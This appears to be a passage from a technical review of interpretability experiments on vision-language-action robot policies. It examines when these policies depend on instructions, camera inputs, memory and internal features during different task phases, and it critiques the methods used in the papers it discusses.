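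When the arm is near the object, the policy seems to continue the old task because the scene indicates what that task is. In the demonstrations, an arm just above a wine bottle probably almost always goes on to grasp it, so a policy can predict the next action without the instruction. The network doesn't have to remember the goal to appear committed to it, because the arm's position already reflects that goal.

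Causeway edits activations in a way that takes the arm's position into account. It computes which change to the activations would move the arm towards a pose from the new task's demonstrations, and adds that change at each query until the arm arrives. The policy then finishes the task unaided. When the researchers instead added the difference between the activations under the new and old instructions, success was no higher than with the new instruction alone, so strengthening the instruction's signal was not enough.

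Wang and colleagues also tested which instructions still worked partway through a task by restarting OpenVLA-OFT from states along each task and giving it each of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions. From the initial pose, it reached the right object for all ten. Along one task, the number fell to two and then rose to four. The number would not have risen if the policy simply lost flexibility over time, and they conclude that the effect depends on the state. This supports the objection, but it also shows how much an instruction's effect can vary within an episode.

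In tests on a real robot arm running π0.5, the instruction was switched at points chosen by state instead of step number. A new instruction alone succeeded in 42.9% of trials in the middle of the approach, 14.3% just before the grasp and 17.1% after the first task, with 35 trials at each point. With Causeway, the rates were 100%, 94.3% and 82.9%.

### When two phases look the same

The objection assumes that the current observation shows which phase the task is in. *Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining* (2026) gives the counterexample of a robot cooking soup, which has to know whether it has already added salt. The soup may look the same either way. *UniMem* (2026) calls this perceptual aliasing, meaning that two steps have nearly identical observations but require different actions.

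If the observation is the same before and after salt is added, a policy without memory has the same activations in both phases. No probe of those activations can distinguish the phases, and the policy can't act differently in them. *Chronos* (2026) describes the current observation in such cases as a many-to-one projection of the true phase, which the policy can recover only from what happened earlier.

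A policy with memory can use that path. It chooses its actions from the observation, the instruction and a stored record m, so h = f(o, I, m). In *HeLM* (2026), the record is a text that a vision-language model updates when it detects a relevant event. In *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the record combines a compressed summary of the episode with images retrieved from earlier. This policy averaged 62.5% success on four real-robot tasks, against 37.5% for the comparison policy. The largest gains came on repeated actions, where the robot has to track which repetition it is on.

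*MemoryVAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A policy without memory failed badly when the image didn't show how far the task had progressed, while a version with memory averaged 78.0% across five real-robot settings. In one setting, the robot had to pick up a toy a given number of times.

The objection that phase is "only state" still holds if the memory counts as part of the state, because equal values of o, I and m then give equal activations. But this state includes something the scene doesn't show, so a researcher who groups steps by how the scene looks will mix the two phases of the soup task. The researcher can separate them only by using the episode's history or reading the memory.

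### Whether a policy uses the previous frame

Some VLAs receive recent camera frames along with the current one but may not use them. In July 2026, researchers audited how three such models (Octo-Small, Octo-Base and CronusVLA) use visual history, giving each model two scores. The "present" score (A1) measures how well a linear probe can recover the past frame's content from the model's activations. The "unique to the past" score (A4) measures how much of that information the current frame doesn't provide.

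For Octo-Small, A1 was 0.389 and A4 was 0.019. The past frame was therefore decodable, but almost everything the probe recovered was also available from the current frame. This makes sense when the frames are close together, because if a cup has moved two millimetres, its current position is a good estimate of its previous one. The other two models showed the same pattern, with A4 scores of 0.015 and −0.011.

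The researchers then replaced the activations for the past frame with those from another example and measured how much the predicted action changed. At layer 4 of Octo-Small, the effect was 0.087 with a normal current frame and 0.141 when the current frame was completely black. This increase was significant but had disappeared by layer 6. Partial occlusion, heavy occlusion and blur did not increase the effect significantly. The researchers conclude that Octo-Small uses history only as a fallback when the current frame contains no visual information.

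The test shows that the model relies more on history when the current frame is missing. "Only" is too strong, because at the network's first layer the effect was 0.481 with a black frame and still 0.356 with a normal one.

CronusVLA showed the reverse dependence, with history having a larger effect when the frame was normal (0.050) than when it was occluded (0.036). Inserting another example's history also pushed CronusVLA's action towards the action for that example, but it did not help Octo-Small cope with the missing frame. Models that hold almost no unique information about the past can therefore still differ in when the past influences their actions.

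The audit was open-loop and used fixed images, so the results don't show whether a changed action would have led to failure. The tests also covered only a single past frame, which could not show whether the robot had completed a step a minute earlier, such as salting soup. The situation that triggers the fallback was also rare, as only three of 250 pairs of frames from real robot recordings were candidates for a natural occlusion of the current view.

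### Changing one remembered fact

Explicit memory modules are meant to supply information that a single past frame can't. Researchers usually test them by turning the memory off and comparing success rates. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, argue that this comparison doesn't show whether the robot used a remembered fact, because turning off the memory also changes the computation. They propose four separate questions: whether memory improves success overall, under what conditions it can help, whether changing the memory alters outcomes, and whether those effects depend on the relevant fact.

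For the last question, they replace a stored record with one that contains either the same relevant fact or a different one. A policy that uses the fact should react more strongly when the fact changes. They also make the smallest possible numerical change to the stored values to see how easily any disturbance alters the outcome.

They distinguish the net benefit D from the sensitivity ρ:

D = (b − c)/n and ρ = (b + c)/n

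Here n is the number of paired episodes, b is the number that change from success to failure after the intervention, and c is the number that change from failure to success. In one version of Remember Color, a simulated task about recalling a colour, putting a different fact into memory changed 31 of 193 outcomes, 19 from success to failure and 12 from failure to success. So ρ was 16.1%, but D was only 3.6 percentage points. The earlier measure U is also a net difference, so a timed intervention can have a small U even if it changes the outcomes of many episodes.

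Across 388 pairs from two versions of Remember Color, exact repeats changed no outcomes. The smallest numerical change altered 11.9% of outcomes, a same-fact replacement 13.1%, and a different-fact replacement 14.2%. The outcomes were therefore sensitive to almost any edit, and changing the fact had no clear additional effect. Part of the 11.9% may come from the procedure for installing the edit, which the exact repeats skipped.

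This is weak evidence about what memory could do, because the robot chose the colour barely better than chance and saw the cue again in the second attempt, when the replacement took effect. But if almost any edit during approach changes one outcome in eight, a researcher using timed interventions needs a control that preserves the concept before attributing the change to the concept.

In Shell Game, where the robot must find the right cup, Luo and colleagues blacked out the camera from step 6 until the end of the episode. Access to memory then raised success from 69.5% to 73.5%. With the camera on, the difference was half a percentage point and not statistically detectable. This pattern resembles the fallback in Octo-Small. However, any touch of the right cup counts as success, even after a wrong one, so the robot could succeed without remembering the cup.

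Their own benchmark, ChainBench, requires memory. The robot sees which drawer an object is in, goes through several unrelated episodes, and then has to choose between two closed drawers that look the same whichever one holds the object. Over 202 trials, it chose correctly 53.0% of the time without memory and every time with it. Memory raised task success from 39.1% to 74.3%. In the remaining failures, the robot chose correctly but π0.5 failed to carry out the movement.

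In a separate test on 401 trials, putting a different fact into memory changed every choice, while replacing the memory with one that held the same fact, or making a tiny numerical change, altered none. This is clear evidence that the choice depended on the fact. But a simple scripted procedure read the memory and made the choice, so the result doesn't show that a learned policy would use its memory the same way.

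### The action chunk as a short commitment

Even a policy without a memory module commits the robot to a short series of actions when it outputs an action chunk. Suppose a robot carries out ten actions per query, and someone moves the bowl just after a query. The robot continues towards the old position until the ten actions run out, which takes half a second at LIBERO's speed. A second robot in the same pose that queries its policy just after the bowl moves can respond immediately. The two robots have the same scene and instruction but move differently because a different number of steps has passed since each one's last query.

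The chunk resembles motor preparation in one respect, since the system chooses a movement before making it. The comparison fails in several others:

- **Storage:** The robot stores the chunk as a list of finished commands outside the network. The motor cortex holds a prepared reach in neural activity, which then develops into the activity that drives the muscles. The network has no separate pattern of activity for executing the chunk.
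- **Waiting:** A monkey can hold a plan until the go cue. A robot usually starts a chunk as soon as it is ready. The three policies in the Causeway experiments took between 75 and 128 ms to compute one.
- **Revision:** Monkeys can correct a reach that is already under way, and activity reappears in the preparatory dimensions as they do so. A robot that follows its chunk to the end can't respond to a new target until the next query.
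- **Discarded plans:** *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026) describes policies that can predict more actions than the robot carries out before the next query. If a policy predicts 50 actions and the robot carries out ten, the other 40 never happen. A probe might decode a movement planned for 30 steps ahead that the robot will never make.

*When Plans Change, Remember* (2026) uses the chunk for memory as well as control. At each query, the policy first computes a plan from its existing memory, then uses a signal from this computation to help decide whether to store the new observation. The plan can therefore influence later queries, but only through a memory that the designers added.

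### Replaying one task's activations in another

Grant and colleagues used activation injection to test whether a policy acts on a goal or replays a movement. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and injected them into the network while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot's actions were closer in direction to those of the recorded task than to those of the current task. It completed the current task only 2.6% of the time.

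Random edits of the same size did not have this effect. In 200 episodes, the actions were closer to the recorded task 45.5% of the time, which is about chance. The result also varied between models, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. For OpenVLA-OFT it was 96.4% excluding steps on which the action was about equally close to both tasks, and 77.9% including them.

They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm, using two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks.

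| Condition | Instruction for the toy, activations from the blocks | Instruction for the blocks, activations from the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random edit of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The table shows how often the arm performed the task from the recording. In the eight trials that didn't count as the toy task, the arm first reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. In another test, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on nothing or picked up whatever block was there. Without injection, the policy reached for the object in its new position.

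Grant and colleagues interpret this as a motor program tied to positions in the workspace. But the way they injected the activations makes it hard to draw this conclusion. They replaced the activations at all 50 action positions in the last two of the 18 layers that generate the movement, so the live scene had almost no way to affect the result. They show that the resulting action is

a = a_recorded + (ε_new − ε_recorded)

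where ε is the random noise from which the policy starts to generate each chunk. If the noise is the same, the policy outputs the recorded action exactly. The simulations drew new noise, while the robot experiment reused the recorded noise.

The injection therefore amounts to playing back recorded commands. Even a policy that located every object perfectly would send the arm to the old position if a researcher replayed its commands from the same starting pose. The experiment shows that the last layers contain enough information to determine the movement, as one would expect of layers so close to the output. It doesn't show that the policy normally stores a movement and replays it. π0.5 may still rely on memorised positions, but the evidence for that comes from trials without injection, where it fails when objects move.

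A weaker injection is more informative because it leaves part of the live computation in place. With a mixture of 25% recorded and 75% live activations, 4 of 35 episodes followed the recorded task, compared with 34 of 35 when the mixture was half recorded and half live.

The injection also continued at every step until the recording ended, rather than being limited to one phase, so it can't show when the policy depends on this information. The researchers did test whether the order of the recorded steps mattered. In three retrained versions of π0.5, the robot followed the recorded task in 98% to 100% of episodes when the steps were in order and in 70% to 72% when they were shuffled. Because the rate stayed this high after shuffling, it can't by itself establish that the robot reproduced the whole movement in sequence.

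A different experiment by Grant and colleagues gives better evidence for a goal. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and edited an early layer of the vision-language part of π0.5 at the instruction's positions, so later layers could still use the live scene to work out the movement. Adding a single direction for the chosen task raised the number of successful episodes from 12 to 113 out of 150, compared with 6 for a random direction, 2 for edits for other tasks, and 139 for the real instruction. The edit restored a goal that the policy could already pursue in that scene, so the experiment doesn't show that an edit could override a competing instruction.

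The layer matters because π0.5 seems to combine the instruction with the image early in each query. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) prevented the action-generating part of π0.5 from accessing the text. Success on LIBERO-Goal stayed at about 96%, presumably because the earlier computation had already mixed the instruction into the image activations. When they blocked the exchange between text and image during that earlier computation, success fell to 11.5%. But on the longer tasks of LIBERO-10, hiding the text during action generation reduced success from 93.5% to 39.0%.

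Later layers can also contain information about the goal that doesn't control which task the robot performs. Grant and colleagues found 20 of 1,024 dimensions in the last action-generating layer that helped distinguish four tasks with 71.9% accuracy. When they replaced only these dimensions with values from another task, the robot usually still completed its original task. The edit may have been too small to redirect the robot, but the result is a reason not to assume that a goal decoded from a layer controls the arm.

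The goal edit could also show how long π0.5 needs its goal. An experimenter could apply the edit only until the gripper is close to the object, then leave the filler words unedited. If the robot still finished the task, the policy would by then be relying on the scene instead of the instruction. If the robot stopped or changed course, the policy would still need to read its goal at that stage.

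## Measuring which inputs matter in which phase

A policy that reads its instruction and camera images at every query may still need some of those inputs only in certain phases. An experimenter can test this by replacing one input during one phase and checking whether the robot still succeeds. Kim and Park's method, IMPACT-VLA, does this for combinations of every input and every phase. They applied it to OpenVLA-OFT, which receives the instruction, images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and proprioception (the gripper's position, orientation and opening).

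### Finding the phases

Kim and Park start with one successful episode per task and look for moments when the motor commands change. They divide each channel of the command by its standard deviation over the episode, so that large and small movements count equally. For each possible boundary, they then compute a CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic:

C = √(n_L n_R / (n_L + n_R)) × |average before − average after|

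n_L and n_R are the numbers of steps before and after the boundary. Suppose the gripper command is −1 for 40 steps and +1 for the next 56. Its standard deviation is 0.99, so the scaled averages differ by 2.03 and C is 9.8. Kim and Park require C to exceed 5 for a boundary. A channel whose average shifts by one standard deviation halfway through a 96-step episode has a C of 4.9, so it produces no boundary.

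They keep the strongest change in each channel and merge changes that fall within eight steps of each other. OpenVLA-OFT receives new inputs only every eight steps, so they move each boundary to the nearest query, for example from step 43 to step 40, and merge any phase shorter than one chunk with a neighbour. This gave three to six phases per task, most often five. The phases are unnamed stretches of similar commands, so a label such as "approach" is an interpretation.

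### Dividing the credit for success

Each pairing of a phase with an input is a block, so a task with five phases and four inputs has 20 blocks. For any set S of blocks, V(S) is the success rate when the experimenter leaves the blocks in S intact and replaces all the others.

Replacing one block at a time gives the timed effect U, but U can miss inputs that substitute for each other. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time when it has at least one of two blocks, and never when it has neither. Replacing either block alone doesn't change the success rate, so U is 0 for both, even though the policy needs at least one of them.

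Shapley attribution avoids this by imagining that an experimenter restores the blocks one by one, and averaging each block's gain over every possible order:

φ_b = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [V(S ∪ {b}) − V(S)]

N is the number of blocks, and the sum covers every set S of blocks that leaves out block b. The factorial factor is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the blocks in S come before b.

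For example, suppose block 1 is the instruction in an early phase and block 2 is the wrist camera in a later phase. The success rate is 0 with neither block, 0.1 with block 1 alone, 0.2 with block 2 alone, and 0.9 with both.

| Order of restoring | Gain from block 1 | Gain from block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 first | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Block 2 first | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley contribution) | 0.4 | 0.5 |

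The contributions add up to 0.9, the total success from the two blocks. Their interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.6, so two thirds of the success depends on having both. U would be 0.7 for block 1 and 0.8 for block 2, which counts the 0.6 twice. In the earlier example, where either block was enough, each contribution is 0.45 and the interaction is −0.9.

With 20 blocks, an exact calculation needs the success rates of more than a million sets of blocks. Kim and Park instead sample 128 random orders and run one episode at each stage of each order, which takes 2,688 episodes for 20 blocks. They checked this estimate in a simulated game small enough for an exact calculation. With 128 orders, the average error was below 0.03, and the rank correlation with the true contributions was above 0.89.

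An error of 0.03 would matter in LIBERO, because the contributions of all blocks add up to at most 1, so with 20 blocks the average is at most 0.05. If restoring a block turns failure into success in 5% of the sampled orders and otherwise changes nothing, its estimated contribution has a standard error of about 0.02. The method can therefore identify a few blocks with large effects, but it can't reliably rank the many with small effects.

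### Which input came first in each phase

Kim and Park analysed ten tasks from each of LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Spatial, the wrist camera contributed most in the early phases and proprioception became more important later. In LIBERO-Object, the wrist camera was relatively important early, and the fixed camera became more important towards the end. In LIBERO-Goal, the instruction contributed strongly at first, followed by the wrist camera and proprioception.

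The most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks, but Kim and Park give no chance rate for comparison. If the top input in each phase were random, a task with five phases would keep the same one throughout with a probability of (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. Given the number of phases in each task, the top input would change in 29.7 tasks on average. The observed 25 is lower, so the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the changes reflect phase-dependent use or noise.

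A fairer comparison would simulate a policy whose ranking of inputs never changes and measure it with the same sampling error. Some of the changes are also only partial, because inputs can tie for first. Kim and Park counted 92 changes to the set of inputs ranked first or tied for first, but all the inputs in that set were replaced in only 37 of them.

### Other evidence that language matters early

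The result for LIBERO-Goal is more convincing because experiments with other methods support it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that all ten tasks in this group share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without language succeeded in only 9.8% of LIBERO-Goal episodes, compared with 86.0% to 99.6% in the other groups. That policy had never learned to expect an instruction, so an unfamiliar replacement can't explain its failure. The policy needs the instruction at some point in LIBERO-Goal, but this experiment doesn't show when.

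*DeRail* (2026) started OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO-Goal task and then switched to the instruction for another, covering all 90 ordered pairs of tasks. The robot completed the new task in 41.1% of episodes when the switch came at step 10, 22.2% at step 15, and 12.2% at steps 20 and 25. In the Causeway experiments, which used a different selection of tasks, the rate was 5.1% at step 30. So a new instruction seldom redirects this policy when it comes one second into an episode. The rates also depend on how well the robot can reach the new object from an unusual position, and therefore don't measure its use of language alone.

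A second test in *DeRail* avoids that difficulty by keeping the same object. While the robot was approaching a bowl, the researchers replaced its instruction with "remain still".

| What the policy saw | Bowl lifted, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Current images | 20 |
| Current images with only the robot and bowl visible | 17 |
| Both cameras frozen at their first image | 0 |
| Robot hidden from the fixed camera, wrist camera frozen | 0 |

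In this part of the task, the policy did not need the original instruction or most of the scene, but it did need an up-to-date view of the gripper and the bowl. Switching the instruction to "remain still" had no effect, perhaps because the words were unfamiliar. Even after the researchers trained the policy on 100 examples of remaining still, the gripper travelled an average of 7.9 cm in the 20 steps after the switch.

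Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages and found that translation affected the policy's activations mainly at certain steps. Of the 100 failures they sampled, 53 first became irrecoverable while the robot was moving to the target and 18 during the grasp.

They also used gradients to find the steps where small changes to the text would most affect the next action, relative to changes to the image. At those steps, they moved the activations towards ones recorded with English instructions. For π0.5 with Chinese instructions, this raised success from 56.7% to 80.3%. Correcting the same number of random steps raised it only to 65.8%, while correcting every step raised it to 79.6%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the language-sensitive steps. This intervention is better evidence than the gradients because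 it changed behaviour in closed loop, whereas the gradients measure only effects on the next action.

### Missing information or strange input

Kim and Park removed each image by replacing it with the average of all images from the same group of tasks. They replaced proprioception with its average value and the instruction with an empty string. OpenVLA-OFT may fail on these inputs because they are unlike its training data, even in a phase where it doesn't need the missing information.

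Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images. The block rankings from the four versions had correlations of 0.73 to 0.82, so the results don't depend on one kind of image. But all four kinds are unfamiliar to the policy. As described, the alternatives also apply only to the cameras, so the language result still depends on the empty string.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) notes that policies tuned on LIBERO carry out a default task when the instruction is empty or meaningless, so an empty instruction isn't a neutral input. On LIBERO-Goal, Ide and colleagues found that every model they tested completed the intended task in fewer than 10% of episodes when the instruction was empty. When given the instruction for another task in the same scene, the models completed that other task in 76% to 99% of episodes and never completed the original one.

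*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) uses such a wrong instruction to avoid the problem of unfamiliar text. It defines the language share as

(success with the correct instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the correct instruction

For OpenVLA-OFT, this share was 100% on LIBERO-Goal and 2% on LIBERO-Object. It is an upper bound on how much the policy needs the instruction, because a wrong instruction also gives the policy a false goal. For a timed test, an experimenter could try both a wrong instruction and a vague one in the same phase. If the wrong instruction redirects the robot but the vague one does no harm, the policy still responds to language in that phase without depending on it.

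In *DeRail*, giving OpenVLA-OFT the instruction "remain still" for whole episodes cut its success on LIBERO-Spatial from 97.6% to 58.4%. Yet the policy trained without language in *LangForce* reached 90.2% on the same tasks, so the scene contains nearly all the information they require. Much of the drop probably reflects how OpenVLA-OFT has learned to respond to text rather than a lack of information.

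### Separating a change from its timing

A replacement in a late phase may also do less harm simply because the robot has less left to do. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, separated these effects using CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row. Each test has three runs that are identical until one of the instructions begins. In Base nothing changes, in Pre the change is present from the start of that instruction, and in Mid it arrives while the robot is moving. The total effect on success is

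Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre)

The first term is the effect of the changed world, and the second is the effect of timing. Across eight kinds of change and ten policies, the total effect averaged −6.9 percentage points, the sum of −9.3 from the changed world and +2.4 from timing.

Changes to what the robot saw, such as sensor noise or a shifted camera, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion. The timing of physical changes, such as moving the target or pushing the arm, had no detectable effect. When Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but left the altered view in place, the mid-motion advantage disappeared for all ten policies. The robot's earlier progress is therefore a good explanation for most of that advantage. Pakdamansavoji also found that, among the six policies that execute more than one action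 per query, whether queued actions helped varied by policy.

A camera's low contribution in the last phase is therefore ambiguous. The policy may use that camera less then, or the arm may already be so close to the goal that poor actions are good enough. Changing the instruction had the opposite pattern and reduced performance by 9.4 points more mid-motion than at the start. This fits the switching experiments, though it comes from an exploratory set of 230 cases.

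Pakdamansavoji also ran controls that replayed an episode up to the planned change and then changed nothing. In 290 of 293 such runs, the outcome of every instruction stayed the same. This consistency makes small differences easier to interpret than in the memory experiments by Luo and colleagues, where even tiny edits changed outcomes.

### How much the phases improve the ranking

Kim and Park tested whether dividing the episode into phases helps identify important inputs. They summed each input's contributions over all phases, replaced the highest-scoring input, and measured the drop in success. The average drop was 0.948 with phases based on the motor commands, 0.931 with phases of equal length, and 0.915 when they analysed whole episodes. The differences were statistically clear but small. About half of the 3.3-point gain came from dividing the episode into equal phases, and the other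 half from basing the boundaries on the motor commands instead.

This test replaces the chosen input for the whole episode, so it doesn't check whether the method found the right phase. In a second test, which uses individual blocks, Kim and Park ranked the blocks by several methods, then either replaced the top one to five or kept only those. The scores below summarise the results across these block counts.

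| How the blocks were ranked | Success lost by replacing top blocks | Success regained by keeping only top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley across all phases | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Replacing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The full method clearly beat a ranking based on the immediate action. Such a ranking would miss delayed effects like that of the toy policy's stored goal. The full method's advantage over analysing each phase separately, with the other phases intact, was not statistically clear.

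Replacing one block at a time also did about as well as the full method at finding blocks whose loss causes failure. A timed claim describes this effect, and measuring it for 20 blocks takes only 21 conditions. The full method was better at finding blocks that support some success by themselves, but even its top blocks restored little success. OpenVLA-OFT apparently needs several inputs in several phases to finish a task.

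### When an early loss makes a later input more important

Because Kim and Park analyse all phases together, they can measure interactions between phases. The strongest positive interaction was between the wrist camera in an earlier phase and proprioception in a later one. A plausible reason is that proprioception helps little in the later phase if the robot never reached the object.

A re-test of 150 pairs of blocks used fresh sets of intact and replaced inputs. The 52 pairs selected as complementary had an average interaction of +0.182, compared with +0.006 for 60 control pairs. The 38 pairs selected as redundant averaged −0.066, and the sign was less consistent from pair to pair. The evidence that inputs depend on each other across phases is stronger than the evidence that they replace each other.

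Kim and Park also report that later inputs became 3.3 times as useful when they replaced earlier ones. Across 1,046 pairs with a negative interaction, restoring the later block raised success by 0.025 when the earlier one was intact and by 0.082 when it was missing. But a negative interaction means that the later block adds more when the earlier one is missing, so selecting these pairs guaranteed some increase.

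Selection can produce a large ratio from noise alone. Suppose a later block always adds 0.05, with or without the earlier one, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. If a researcher keeps only the pairs in which the later block seems to add more without the earlier one, the two averages will be about 0.033 and 0.067. The later block then seems twice as useful without the earlier one, although its true contribution is the same in both cases. The re-test suggests that some of the redundancy is real, but it covered only the strongest pairs and can't confirm the factor of 3.3.

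### Recovering success without recovering the path

After losing an input early, a robot can recover in two senses. In behavioural recovery, the gripper moves back towards the path it took in the reference episode. In functional recovery, the robot completes the task, whatever path it takes. To count either as an effect of a later block j, Kim and Park compare runs with and without that block. For functional recovery after the loss of an early block i, they calculate

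F = [V(without i) − V(without i and j)] − [V(all) − V(without j)]

F is positive if j contributes more to success when i is missing. For example, suppose the success rates are 0.95 with all blocks, 0.93 without j, 0.90 without i, and 0.40 without either. Then F = 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, so j almost completely makes up for the loss of i.

They looked only at pairs where replacing the early block had already moved the gripper off its path before the later phase began.

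| Type of recovery | Complementary pairs | Redundant pairs | Control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 20.0% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Functional | 6.0% | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| Both | 2.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% |

Behavioural recovery was most common in the control pairs, so a return to the original path is poor evidence that a later input rescued the task. The high rate of functional recovery in redundant pairs partly follows from the measure itself, because F is the negative of the interaction when all other blocks are intact. The more informative result is that 62.5% of redundant pairs showed functional recovery without behavioural recovery, which the gripper's path alone would not reveal.

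Two features of the method may inflate that figure. First, Kim and Park compare positions at the same time step. A gripper that moves half a centimetre per step and falls eight steps behind is four centimetres from its reference position, even if it follows the same path.

Second, the last phase continues until the episode ends. The reference episode might take about 100 steps, while the limit in LIBERO-Spatial is 220. A policy that regains its inputs in the last phase may therefore have more than 100 steps left, enough to do the whole task from its current position. This would count as functional recovery without behavioural recovery, but it would show only that the policy had time to start again, not that a late input normally replaces an early one. Repeating the analysis with a shorter time limit would test this explanation.

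Research on recovery from brain damage similarly distinguishes true recovery, in which the original movement returns, from compensation, in which another movement achieves the same result. *Accounting for the valley of recovery during post-stroke rehabilitation training* describes monkeys with damage to the primary motor cortex that at first picked up food using only the index finger. They later regained the normal grip between finger and thumb, but their success rate fell during the change. Success can therefore fall while movement quality improves, so a study of recovery has to measure both.

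### How boundaries create or hide an effect

Suppose an episode has ten queries. Replacing the instruction at any one of the first four queries lowers the success rate by 0.08, and replacing it later has no effect. Replacing the wrist camera image at any one of the third to sixth queries lowers the success rate by 0.10. For simplicity, assume these effects add up. The apparent importance of each input in a phase then depends on where the first phase ends.

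| End of first phase | Instruction, first phase | Wrist camera, first phase | Instruction, second phase | Wrist camera, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After query 4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| After query 6 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

With the earlier boundary, the instruction matters most in the first phase and the wrist camera in the second. With the later one, the wrist camera matters most in the first phase and neither input matters in the second, although the policy hasn't changed. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* describes the same problem in archaeology, where dividing history into periods can distort a trend, and calls it the modifiable temporal unit problem.

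Phase length can also make an input appear to matter more in one phase than another. If replacing an input has an effect of 0.03 per query in every phase, the total is 0.06 in a phase of two queries and 0.24 in a phase of eight. Dividing by the length of the phase corrects this. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) found that this correction usually improved Shapley explanations of recorded signals. The number of segments mattered more than the method of choosing them, and segments of equal length usually did as well as or better than more elaborate ones. Their classifiers didn't act on the world, but Kim and Park's small gain from placing boundaries at changes in the motor commands is consistent with these segmentation results.

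Placing phase boundaries at changes in movement has a drawback if those changes are the critical moments, because a boundary in the middle of a transition splits an input's effect between two phases. Moving the boundary to the nearest query can then shift most of the effect into one of them. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether transitions are critical in a simulated assembly task. For ten steps at a time, they replaced the actions of a camera-only policy with those of a policy that also used proprioception. The swap had little effect while the robot continued a movement, but reduced success during a transition, such as locating the base for assembly.

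Automatically detected boundaries also may not match what a person would call a phase. Lu and colleagues compared their change-point method with human labels. It found 97% of the transitions that people had marked, but only 73% of the transitions it reported matched a human label. At those rates, it would report about 36 unmatched transitions for every 100 that people marked. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of these are real changes in motion that people overlooked. They also found that training worked better when transitions were treated as gradual rather than sudden.

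Using a single reference episode is another source of error, because a second successful run might pause before the grasp or take a different route. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) instead calibrates its phases from 20 undisturbed runs per task, using events such as the first movement of the target object. An experimenter could also detect such events during the altered run, so a delayed arm would remain in the approach phase until it touched the object. But if the robot never picks up the object, the carrying phase never begins, and any intervention planned for that phase doesn't happen.

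A more direct check is to repeat the attribution with every boundary moved one query earlier or later and report which effects remain. Researchers could also drop the phases and treat each input at each query as its own block. A 97-step episode with 13 queries and four inputs would have 52 blocks. At 128 orders, this would take 6,784 episodes per task instead of the 2,688 needed for five phases. But the average contribution would be at most 0.02, about the size of the sampling error, so telling neighbouring queries apart would take many more orders.

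## Measuring which internal features matter in which phase

Kim and Park could list a policy's four inputs and replace each one in every phase. An SAE can produce thousands of internal features, and nobody knows in advance what most of them do. Testing them all in every phase would take far too many episodes, so researchers first need a way to choose which features to test.

### Finding features that change at events

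Jin and colleagues look for features whose activity changes when the robot does something recognisable, such as grasping an object. They first pick keyframes at the bends in the gripper's path. This step uses only the path, so the choice of keyframes doesn't depend on the features, but it misses any event that leaves the path unchanged, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

They then group the keyframes from many episodes of a task into recurring events. They describe each keyframe by the camera images around it, the position and opening of the gripper, and how far through the episode it comes. Position alone isn't enough to tell events apart, since a robot may grasp and release an object in nearly the same place. Keyframes with similar descriptions form a cluster, and they drop any cluster that appears in fewer than half of the episodes. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, this left 36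 recurring events across the ten tasks.

To score a feature at a keyframe, they take its activation z from five steps before the keyframe (at step t) to five steps after, and compare it with a template q:

s = max(0, Σ q(δ) · z(t + δ)), summed over δ = −5, …, 5

The three templates are a pulse that peaks at the keyframe, a step up, and a step down. Each has a norm of one and a mean of zero, so a constant activation scores zero. For example, a feature that stays at 8 scores 0, while one that jumps from 0 to 2 at the keyframe scores 3.3 on the step-up template, although its average activation is only 1.1.

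To rank features for a whole group of tasks, Jin and colleagues average the scores over all recurring events. This favours features that change at many kinds of event. A feature that scores 3.3 at all 36 events averages 3.3, while one that scores 10 at a single event and 0 at the rest averages 0.28.

The last step is to edit one feature and run the policy in closed loop:

h′ = h + (α − 1)·z·d

Here d is the feature's direction, and setting α = 0 silences the feature.

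### What silencing the features did

For comparison, Jin and colleagues also ranked features by average activity near events and, separately, over whole episodes, and drew a random set from the remaining active features. They silenced the top features of each ranking one at a time, for the whole episode. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points. For π0.5, it gives the range across the four layers tested in each part of the network. The "action expert" is the part that produces the movement.

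| Part of the policy | Success without edits | Event-aligned | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
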